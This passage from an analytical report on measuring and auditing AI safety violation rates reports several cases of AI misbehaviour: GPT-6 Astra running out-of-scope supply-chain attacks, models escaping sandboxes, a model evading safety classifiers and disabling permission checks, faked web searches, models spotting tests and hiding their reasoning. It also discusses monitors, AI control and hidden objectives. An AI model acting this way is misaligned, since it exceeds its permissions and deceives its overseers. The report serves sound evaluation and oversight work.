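If precision and TPR are both 95%, the misses and false alarms cancel out and the 65% is right. But a precision of 100% with a TPR of 90.5% gives the same F1 score, and the true share would then be 72%. With the two values swapped, it would be 59%. The total could therefore be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the one from sampling. An F1 score for sexualised images in general also gives little idea of the error for the much rarer images of children. If nobody checked those images by hand, a false positive rate of 0.1% would add 20 to the sample's count, about a fifth of the 101.

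AI Forensics and The New York Times also made their own counts at about the same time. AI Forensics looked for people in minimal attire (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which images were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Share |
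|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women (conservative estimate) | 41% |

The three shares are compatible because they are based on different definitions and dates. The figures for young people differ for the same reason. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualised, while CCDH's 0.5% covers only sexualised images of likely children.

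Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. The 3 million figure is therefore not an estimate of images made without consent. CCDH also used its own definition of a sexualised image, which may differ from the developer's rules. The 65% figure is a share of images, and requests that Grok refused left no images to sample, so it can't show how often Grok complied.

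The estimate also applies only to a particular two-week period. X restricted the feature on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs. Estimating the prevalence in February would have required a new sample.

### Forecasting prevalence before release

People could count Grok's images only after Grok had posted them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tries to estimate prevalence while it can still change the model.

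To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model with fixed instructions then labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model so that the researchers can check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

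The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15. It also compares the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from past conversations. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual test 7 times.

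A much simpler forecast, that every rate for GPT-5.4 would be the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Developers most need to know about the large changes, and of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight.

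The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, and calculate that without those differences no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but a manager who received the forecast of 1.7 could not have known that it was badly wrong.

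The same judge produced both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so agreement between them shows only that the simulation reproduces what the judge flags. If the judge missed half of the violations both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly and still be half the true rate. OpenAI also estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and the researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

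Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether public ones could be used instead. The researchers tried WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could therefore use public chats to estimate roughly how common a failure is, but not to tell reliably which of two similar models is safer.

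The invented bank has no earlier assistant whose conversations it could replay. It could instead use messages that customers sent to its human staff, though people may write differently to a machine.

A test that uses real conversations doesn't necessarily estimate prevalence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations that the company's existing models had handled poorly, and warns that these rates do not represent average traffic. The card also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is closer to a prevalence estimate, but only for use by OpenAI's own staff, who may ask for different things than its customers do.

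### The tested system and the deployed one

OpenAI ran the difficult conversations on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards that surround it in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test on 28 September 2026 in which it gave models a simulated security task and watched whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. AISI also removed a safeguard, switching off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

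Switching the classifiers off makes sense when the aim is to measure the model's underlying capability, which was AISI's aim in its earlier cyber tests, according to OpenAI's account of them. A working filter would hide what the model does when the filter fails. But the 29.2% rate therefore describes a system without one of its main safeguards. To take two hypothetical blocking rates, the figure would fall to 14.6% if the classifiers stopped half of these attacks and to about 1.5% if they stopped 95%. Only a second set of runs with the classifiers on could show which is closer.

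Other parts of the setup also affect the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human user might have said no. The wording of the task matters too. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. MindStudio, a software company, reports that out-of-scope runs fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500 after a rewording of this kind. Those counts don't match AISI's 29.2% and may come from a different test, so they give only a rough indication of how much a clearer instruction can help.

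The simulated environment can be unrealistic too. In December 2026 AISI reported that two versions of Astra took over a hardened company network in every completed run, again with the models' safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, that AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also said that a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. Some of these differences made the attack easier than it would be in practice and others made it harder, so no single correction factor can convert the result into a success rate for real companies.

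The hypothetical bank can avoid most of these problems by testing its assistant exactly as customers will use it, then repeating the test without the filter. It can reweight the first result by traffic and use the second to see how much it depends on the filter.

### When a model recognises the test

Even with identical settings, a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. AISI names this as the main limitation of its September simulation.

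Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the records from six conventional kinds of test. The conventional tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

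That experiment shows what the model can work out when someone asks. To check whether it also thinks about tests unprompted, the researchers had a monitor search the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for explicit remarks that someone was testing its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming (covertly working against users or developers), 1.2% of samples from tests for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to get a good score), and 0.018% of real conversations.

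There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as models become better at telling tests from real use.

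Recognizing a test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation might attack a target because it thinks nobody can get hurt. After the July incident in which agents acted on the live internet, AISI's researchers weren't sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The 29.2% from the September simulation could therefore be too high or too low for the same model on a real task. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

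Researchers may also find it harder in future to detect when a model recognizes a test. Searching a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what influences it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. If a model never mentions a test, it may not have noticed, or it may have left the thought out. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem because they contain few signs of a test. But attacks like the ones AISI simulated are too rare in ordinary conversations, and too dangerous to try on live systems, so testers still have to invent convincing scenarios.

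## What a report must contain, and how an auditor can check it

If the invented bank tests its assistant with and without the filter and then reweights the results by traffic, it will have several defensible violation rates for one product. An outsider who sees only one needs to know which it is and how the bank produced it. AI developers face the same problem when they publish a system card, the document that describes a new model and its test results.

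### What developers publish now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary that gives the safety results in words. The model's rate of harmless replies to single requests was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election integrity results were also slightly lower, but "within the margin of error". The summary is useful for showing which policy areas changed, but a reader can't tell whether "slightly lower" means one more harmful reply in a thousand or one more in fifty.

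A percentage with a margin is better, but it can still leave the size of the test unclear. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.45% (±0.46) of prohibited requests in its standard mode and 99.06% (±0.36) when it reasoned for longer. If the replies were independent and the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error formula gives about 2,800 replies in each mode. If the margins are single standard errors, it gives about 720. Printing the number of harmless replies and the total number of replies next to the percentage would save readers from having to estimate the test size.

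A denominator also lets readers judge whether a difference between models could be chance. Anthropic tested several models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If every model faced all the scenarios, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21% to 3.1% between the two Mythos versions is too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being evaluated, which may explain some of the fall.

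The same article reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2, the version of this model for general use, than with Fable 5.1, but it does not give the rate for Fable 5.1. The drop could be from 10% of requests to 4.5%, which most users would notice, or from 0.1% to 0.045%, which few would.

Comparisons between cards are even harder because developers revise their tests. *Section 8*, a summary of an appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic added a test category for illegal substances, split one category in two and merged two others. Mythos Preview gave harmless replies 97.84% of the time, 1.4 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is fair if both models answered the revised test set, but a reader who takes the Opus 4.6 figure from that model's own card may be comparing results from two different tests.

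Readers also need to know what result would have changed the developer's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have crossed it. The card gives exact counts for some of this evidence, such as the 13 of 16 participants in one exercise who said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But without a stated threshold, a reader can't tell whether 16 of 16 would have changed the decision.

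A longer card isn't necessarily easier to check. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but some figures in its summary are still hard to use. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An auditor can't convert that to a number of cases without knowing how many outputs were monitored, since it would mean fewer than 100 cases in a million outputs but could mean almost 100,000 in a billion. The card is better at identifying the model tested, stating throughout whether it was Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards.

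Kaur reviewed nine public documents of this sort, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in 2023 to Anthropic's card for Claude 4 in May 2025. Together they gave both the exact numerator and the exact denominator for only one rate of harmful replies. None described how strongly replies were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it leaves out every card since May 2025, so it may understate the quality of current reporting.

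### What the reporting schemes ask for

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each harm category whenever a test finds no violations. The basic fields are the trial unit, the number of trials, the number of violations and the number of replies per prompt. Others cover the correlation between replies, the upper bound, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Testers also state how often their procedure breaks a model known to be unsafe and how often it breaks an acceptable one. The last fields cover how far the result generalises, such as whether the system still refuses when a request is reworded.

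One field asks for the strongest claim the test supports, so that "we observed no harmful outputs" would never appear without that claim. Kaur provides a ladder of claims based on comparing a given violation rate with half that rate. If a test of 520 prompts finds no violations, the developer may divide the odds of the higher rate by ten when that rate is 1%, because doing so takes 458 prompts. When the higher rate is 0.01%, the same step takes about 46,000 prompts, so the developer may claim only the upper bound of 0.57% on the violation rate.

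Kaur writes that the template needs only data that a laboratory already has. That seems optimistic, given how hard it is to measure how often a procedure breaks an acceptable model. The template has no field for the judge's error rates, although 20 of the 60 flags from the invented bank's judge were false alarms. It also has no fields for over-refusal or the failing component, which the bank's engineers would need, though an auditor might not.

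STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, covers reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain which threat a test represents, how they built and graded the test, and how people perform on the same tasks. It also asks how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, which matters because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, which first appeared as a draft in early 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the result.

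The invented bank can borrow from all of these and still fit its report on a page:

| Item | Entry (invented bank) |
|---|---|
| System tested | First release, with the standing instructions, document store and output filter that customers will get |
| Policy | Four prohibitions, each with a written criterion |
| Test set | 400 prompts, 100 per prohibition, written by the bank's testers |
| Trial | One output; five outputs per prompt, each in a new conversation |
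| Result | 60 of 2,000 outputs (3.0%), from 24 of 400 prompts (6.0%) |
| 95% interval for similar prompts | 1.7% to 4.3% of outputs, with a correlation of about 0.5 within prompts |
| Judge | Flags 90% of violations and 1% of acceptable outputs |
| Rate corrected for the judge | 2.2% (0.8% to 3.7% if the judge's error rates are exact) |
| By policy area | Investment advice 30, fraud 18, credit 10, customer data 2 (500 outputs each) |
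| By failing component | Outdated document 24, missing instruction 12, filter miss 14, model 10; blames the component that should have caught the mistake |
| Severity | 40 minor, 18 serious, 2 critical |
| Over-refusal | 30 of 200 permitted questions (15%) |
| Estimated prevalence | 0.39%, plus up to 0.9 points from ordinary questions |
| Not tested | Fraudsters who adapt after a refusal |

Most of these entries come from records the bank already has. The main exception is the judge's error rates, which compliance officers have to measure by labeling outputs. The bank should also attach full records of the two disclosures of customer data.

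Anthropic's agent tests show why the over-refusal entry belongs beside the violation rate. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with permitted security tasks but also the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

### Checking the bank's claim

An auditor's job differs from a tester's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model are true. It counts a legal provision as either one only if the provision specifies what someone must measure or check. A duty to commission an annual audit doesn't qualify unless it specifies what the auditor must examine.

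Suppose the invented bank's marketing department announces that the assistant is "97% safe" and hires an auditor to confirm it. She first has to separate the three kinds of claim the slogan combines, which Chouldechova and colleagues call descriptive, inferential and evaluative. The descriptive claim is that the judge flagged 60 of 2,000 outputs, which she can confirm by recounting the log. The inferential claim is that the assistant would break the policy on about 3% of outputs to similar prompts, and whether that holds depends on how the bank chose its prompts. The evaluative claim is that 3% is safe enough, which she can't check until somebody sets a standard.

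The auditor should also read the criteria for a violation, because a precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". Two auditors would always agree on the count, but it would not measure whether the replies were actually undesirable.

Next she picks 100 of the bank's 400 prompts at random and reruns each one five times. Suppose the bank's log shows 15 violations for those prompts. About six of the 100 prompts will be ones that fail half the time, so her count could fall anywhere from 8 to 22 by chance. A count of 40 would suggest that the assistant had changed or that the bank had left out some results.

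Rerunning the bank's own prompts can't show whether the bank chose easy ones or whether its engineers tuned the assistant on them. To check that, the auditor needs to write new prompts from the policy and keep them private. The comparison is then much less precise, because some sets of 100 prompts contain more hard ones than others. She would expect 15 violations again, but anything from 1 to 29 would be compatible with the bank's report. Kaur likewise recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, because developers can train on public ones.

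To check the judge, the auditor asks licensed advisers to relabel some outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. A random sample of all 2,000 would contain few violations, so she has them relabel all 60 flagged outputs and a random 299 of the other 1,940, mixed together. If they confirm 40 of the 60 and find no violations among the 299, it is likely that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs, or fewer than 20, are violations. The run then contains between 40 and about 60 violations, or 2% to 3% of all outputs. This check doesn't rely on the bank's figures for the judge's accuracy, so it would also reveal whether the bank had exaggerated them.

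Finally, the auditor checks whether customers will get the system that the bank tested. At DEF CON, the organisers learned only during the event that they had connected OLMo to its filter incorrectly. The auditor compares the model version, instructions, filter settings and document store with those in the test log. A single new leaflet in the document store could change the results for investment advice. The auditor also sends some of the test prompts through the bank's public website.

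For the largest models, outsiders may not see the released system before launch. According to thezvi, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing that version is a reasonable way to find out how capable the model could be, but it doesn't give a rate for the released product. Small differences in setup also affect results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions there improved how the model handled harmful requests.

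### How many items an auditor has to check

Financial auditors have long had a method for yes-or-no checks of this kind, called attribute sampling. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment. The auditor can't inspect a hundred thousand payments, so she sets a tolerable rate, the highest share of unapproved payments she would accept, and draws a random sample. If she finds no exceptions, the sample size she needs for 95% confidence is:

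- Sample size = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up

This is the exact formula behind the rule of three, solved for the number of trials. For a tolerable rate of 5%, it gives 59 items, and for 1% it gives 299. She can also allow for a few exceptions if she starts with a larger sample:

| Exceptions allowed | Sample to support "under 5%" | Sample to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
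| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

She has to choose the row before she starts. If she checks 59 items, finds one exception and then extends the sample to 93, she gives the company a second chance to pass. A company with a true exception rate of 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A small sample also makes a good system more likely to fail. If an assistant breaks the policy on 1% of prompts and the tolerable rate is 5%, it has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 59 prompts. A plan that uses 181 prompts and allows up to four violations gives the same protection against bad systems and fails this assistant only 4% of the time. Sending the extra 122 prompts takes little effort when a program does it, but somebody still has to check the judge's verdicts.

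The items also have to be independent, so 59 means 59 unrelated prompts, not repeats or variants of a few.

The method also transfers less well because testers have no complete list of the prompts that someone might send to the invented bank's assistant. A random sample from a company's ledger represents all its payments because the ledger lists every one, but a sample of test prompts supports a claim only about prompts like those the testers wrote.

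Once the assistant is in use, the auditor can sample its conversation log as she would a ledger. She could draw 299 random replies from last month and, if she found no violations, report that fewer than 1% of that month's replies broke the policy. But at the estimated prevalence of 0.39%, she would have only a 31% chance of finding none, so the bank would probably fail a standard it meets. The bank should ask her to draw a larger sample and allow some violations. Passing that test would still be little evidence that the assistant resists fraudsters, because their successes barely change the overall prevalence.

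### Turning a rate into a grade or a verdict

Many readers of an audit want a verdict rather than an interval. Suppose the invented bank's board sets the tolerable violation rate for the whole test set at 5%. The upper end of the measured rate's interval is 4.3%, so the auditor can support a claim that the assistant meets the standard. If the board had set the limit at 1.5%, the whole interval would be above it and the assistant would fail. With a limit of 4%, the measured rate of 3.0% would be below the limit but part of the interval would be above it, so the result would be inconclusive.

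An opinion with only two possible outcomes has to count an inconclusive result as either a pass or a failure. Financial auditors count it as a failure, because they ask whether the evidence supports the claim. A bank that reported "no evidence that we exceed 4%" would be counting it as a pass, and could improve its chances of passing by running a smaller test.

An estimate close to a threshold can cause problems even when nobody is manipulating the results. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development. Thezvi points to a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different, internal model, but a range that includes 2 can't support a confident statement that the factor is below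 2. A reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" wouldn't know how close the estimate was.

AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard and gives each system one of five grades. A system is "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its replies contain violations. The other grades compare its violations with those of a reference based on openly available models. A system is "Very Good" if it has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" if it has up to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" if it has up to three times as many, and "Poor" if it has more.

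If the reference broke the invented bank's policy on 4% of outputs, the assistant's 3.0% would earn a "Good". Its interval of 1.7% to 4.3% extends into "Very Good", so a second test could well give the same assistant a better grade. If the benchmark's organisers later adopted a safer reference with a rate of 1.5%, the assistant would drop to "Fair" without having changed. The grades may help customers compare products this year, but the bank couldn't use them to tell whether its own assistant was improving.

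Grades are easy to understand, and a buyer who can't interpret a confidence interval may make better decisions with them. But Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, which implies that rescoring or aggregating a result can't make it more informative about the system. It can lose information, since a "pass" at a tolerable rate of 5% doesn't distinguish an assistant with a rate of 0.1% from one with a rate of 4%. The auditor can reduce this loss by setting a separate tolerable rate for each rule and printing the counts under the verdict. With a tolerable rate of 1% for fraud, the bank would fail on that rule, because the judge flagged 3.6% of those outputs.

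### Claims that no sample of outputs can support

All of these checks work only if the claim is about outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence of other properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives in a model. They mainly argue that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one. If so, a clean test has a likelihood ratio of one, and an auditor's odds that the model has a hidden objective stay the same however many prompts she sends.

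They define the audit gap as the difference between the access needed for the required evidence and the access outside testers can get. To describe it, they use a scale of access that runs from outputs alone, through documents and partial access to the model's internals, to full access. Their 21-entry inventory covers 17 laws and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions and four entries for comparison. An entry is green if testers routinely have the access they need, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if it requires access that outside testers don't have at scale. Of the seven main cases, only Singapore's testing framework is partly green, and California's law on frontier models is red.

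The inventory is the weaker part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that the ratings are partly a judgement about what testers ought to be able to obtain. The entries for the European Union and California list the same kinds of accepted evidence (tests and documents) but have different colours. A reader who interpreted the two laws differently might well swap the colours. But the argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on them.

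It also doesn't apply to most of what the invented bank's auditor has to check. The bank's policy prohibits certain outputs, and a sample of outputs is direct evidence about them whatever goes on inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are enough to bound bias or robustness and to show that a capability is present, but they object to using the same tests to certify that something hidden is absent.

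For those claims they want evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a probe, like other judges, makes errors. Most of its flags would be false alarms if deceptive replies were rare, and it might miss a form of deception unlike the examples used to train it.

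They therefore propose a trial that combines the probe with two other methods. One is activation patching, in which testers alter parts of the model's internal activity to find out which ones produce a behaviour. The other compares the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would set minimum scores in advance, repeat the work inside a sealed computing environment, and publish the outcome even if the trial failed. They consider the simpler parts feasible for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for models with 405 billion or more.

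Seth and Sankarapu's example of a claim to verify this way is that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Ordinary tests can already check this in part, because it is a claim about outputs. The trial could show that the refusals have an identifiable internal cause, and perhaps that they are less likely to break down when requests use unfamiliar wording. It is much less clear how to apply the trial to the claim that "this model has no hidden objectives", because testers would have to know what kind of objective to look for. Seth and Sankarapu mention an exercise in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data, but the teams in that exercise had an objective to find.

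The best reply to the objection is that behavioural tests need not be the only evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in its models. It supports this with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic says some of these lines of evidence make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

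The value of combining lines of evidence depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose three of them each divide the odds of misalignment by three. If they are independent, together they divide the odds by 27. But if a model behaves well in all three because it recognises a test, the second and third add almost nothing. Kaur argues more generally that when one strategy by the model shapes every result, the results together can't provide more evidence than that strategy allows. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Reviews of the training data or the model's internals are valuable here because the model can't influence them as easily as its answers.

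A developer can also change the claim. If the invented bank lets its assistant prepare payments but requires an employee to approve each one, the bank's safety depends less on the assistant's motives and more on whether employees really check. An auditor can test that with attribute sampling, as she would for any other payment. Researchers call such arrangements, which are meant to limit harm even if the model is misaligned, AI control. Seth and Sankarapu object that control doesn't address the question behind some laws, which is about the model itself. They also accept that if their trial fails, governments should narrow the claims that developers are asked to prove. Until a test can distinguish a model with a hidden objective from one without, an auditor asked to certify that a model has none should decline and offer an opinion on the approvals instead.

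## What regulators can do with the numbers

An auditor can decline to give an opinion, but a regulator who receives the invented bank's results has to decide whether to act on them. How useful the numbers are to her depends on the wording of the legal duty the bank may have broken.

### Absolute and proportionate duties

Some legal duties are absolute, meaning that a single instance of the banned act or result is a breach. A yes-or-no finding is then enough to establish liability, and how often the breach occurs mainly affects the penalty. For example, when authorities set a fine under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, they consider how many people the infringement affected and how long it lasted.

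Other duties are proportionate, meaning that a company has to take reasonable or appropriate measures against a bad result. The result alone doesn't prove a breach. Rates, trends and breakdowns are the main evidence for these duties, because they show how large the risk was, what the company knew about it and whether its measures worked.

If the invented bank is in the EU, the law treats its 30 cases of unlicensed investment advice almost as breaches of an absolute ban and its 2 disclosures of customer data largely as a matter of degree, although the opposite seems more likely at first.

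Suppose the bank launches the assistant, which then shows a customer's balance to a stranger. That single disclosure is a personal data breach, which the bank has to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the GDPR only requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an unauthorised disclosure doesn't by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. It also ruled that the organisation holding the data has to prove that they were adequate. The bank would therefore need its test results as evidence, but if it had seen two disclosures in 500 outputs and launched anyway, it would struggle to call its measures appropriate.

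EU law requires a licence to provide investment advice and makes no exception for firms that tried hard to avoid giving any. But the requirement applies to firms that provide the service "as a regular occupation or business", so how often a firm gives advice helps determine whether it broke the law. At the bank's estimated rate of 300 violations per 100,000 replies, the advice would look regular. At one per million replies, or about one a year with the bank's traffic, its lawyers could reasonably argue that the bank doesn't provide investment advice.

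These are duties towards customers, and no customer saw the 60 outputs in the test. The results are evidence of what would happen after a launch and of what the bank knew before it.

### What the AI laws require

Most of the duties in recent AI laws are about process. None of the regimes below sets a maximum violation rate.

| Regime | What it requires | Figures, intervals or breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
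| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models evaluate them, including by adversarial testing | Results and metrics, which the developer chooses |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories run rigorous evaluations and report them to the Commission's AI Office | Attention to sample size and statistical power, but no set format |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Summaries of assessment results, with no set metric |
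| California AB 1405 | AI auditors enrol in a state registry | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | None prescribed |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. An annex requires the technical documentation to include evaluation results, criteria and metrics. A developer could apparently meet this requirement by reporting either a one-shot rate or a best-of-100 rate, which could differ by a factor of fifty for the same model.

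The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories decide in advance, in measurable terms, how much risk they will accept. They also commit to reproducible and valid evaluations, and the Code lists adequate samples, statistical significance and power as signs of validity. Their reports to the AI Office include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If 3% of the outputs were violations, five random ones would include none 86% of the time. Five samples can therefore show the AI Office what the test was like, but they can't confirm the violation rate.

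Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate is the most useful for getting comparable numbers, because the Commission could send the same private prompts to several models and use the same judge for all of them, whereas developers' own reports use different prompts and judges.

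Illinois has gone further than other US states on audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of three state laws, notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires independent audits. Under Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must also make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

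Illinois sets fairly strict rules for the auditor. She must be competent in the safety of frontier AI models and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that her payment can't depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini writes that she gets unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and that her report must address whether the developer "substantially complied".

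An auditor mostly compares the developer with its own promises. If the developer commits in its framework to a violation rate below 1% on a named test, the auditor can recount the violations and check the interval. If it promises only "rigorous evaluation", she can confirm little more than that some evaluation took place. A developer that wants to avoid adverse audit findings therefore has a reason to keep numbers out of its framework. The law also requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Tables of counts would be easy to compare in this format, but a summary can be machine-readable and still report only "no significant risk identified".

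New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The duty depends on a binary finding, whether an incident occurred, so a developer has to report one even if it happened only once in a billion conversations. California's AB 1405 covers auditors' identity and conduct and gives the public a way to report misconduct, but it doesn't specify what auditors should measure. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 isn't legally enforceable, so a company that hired an outside auditor and ignored the findings would break its commitment but face no legal penalty under the accord.

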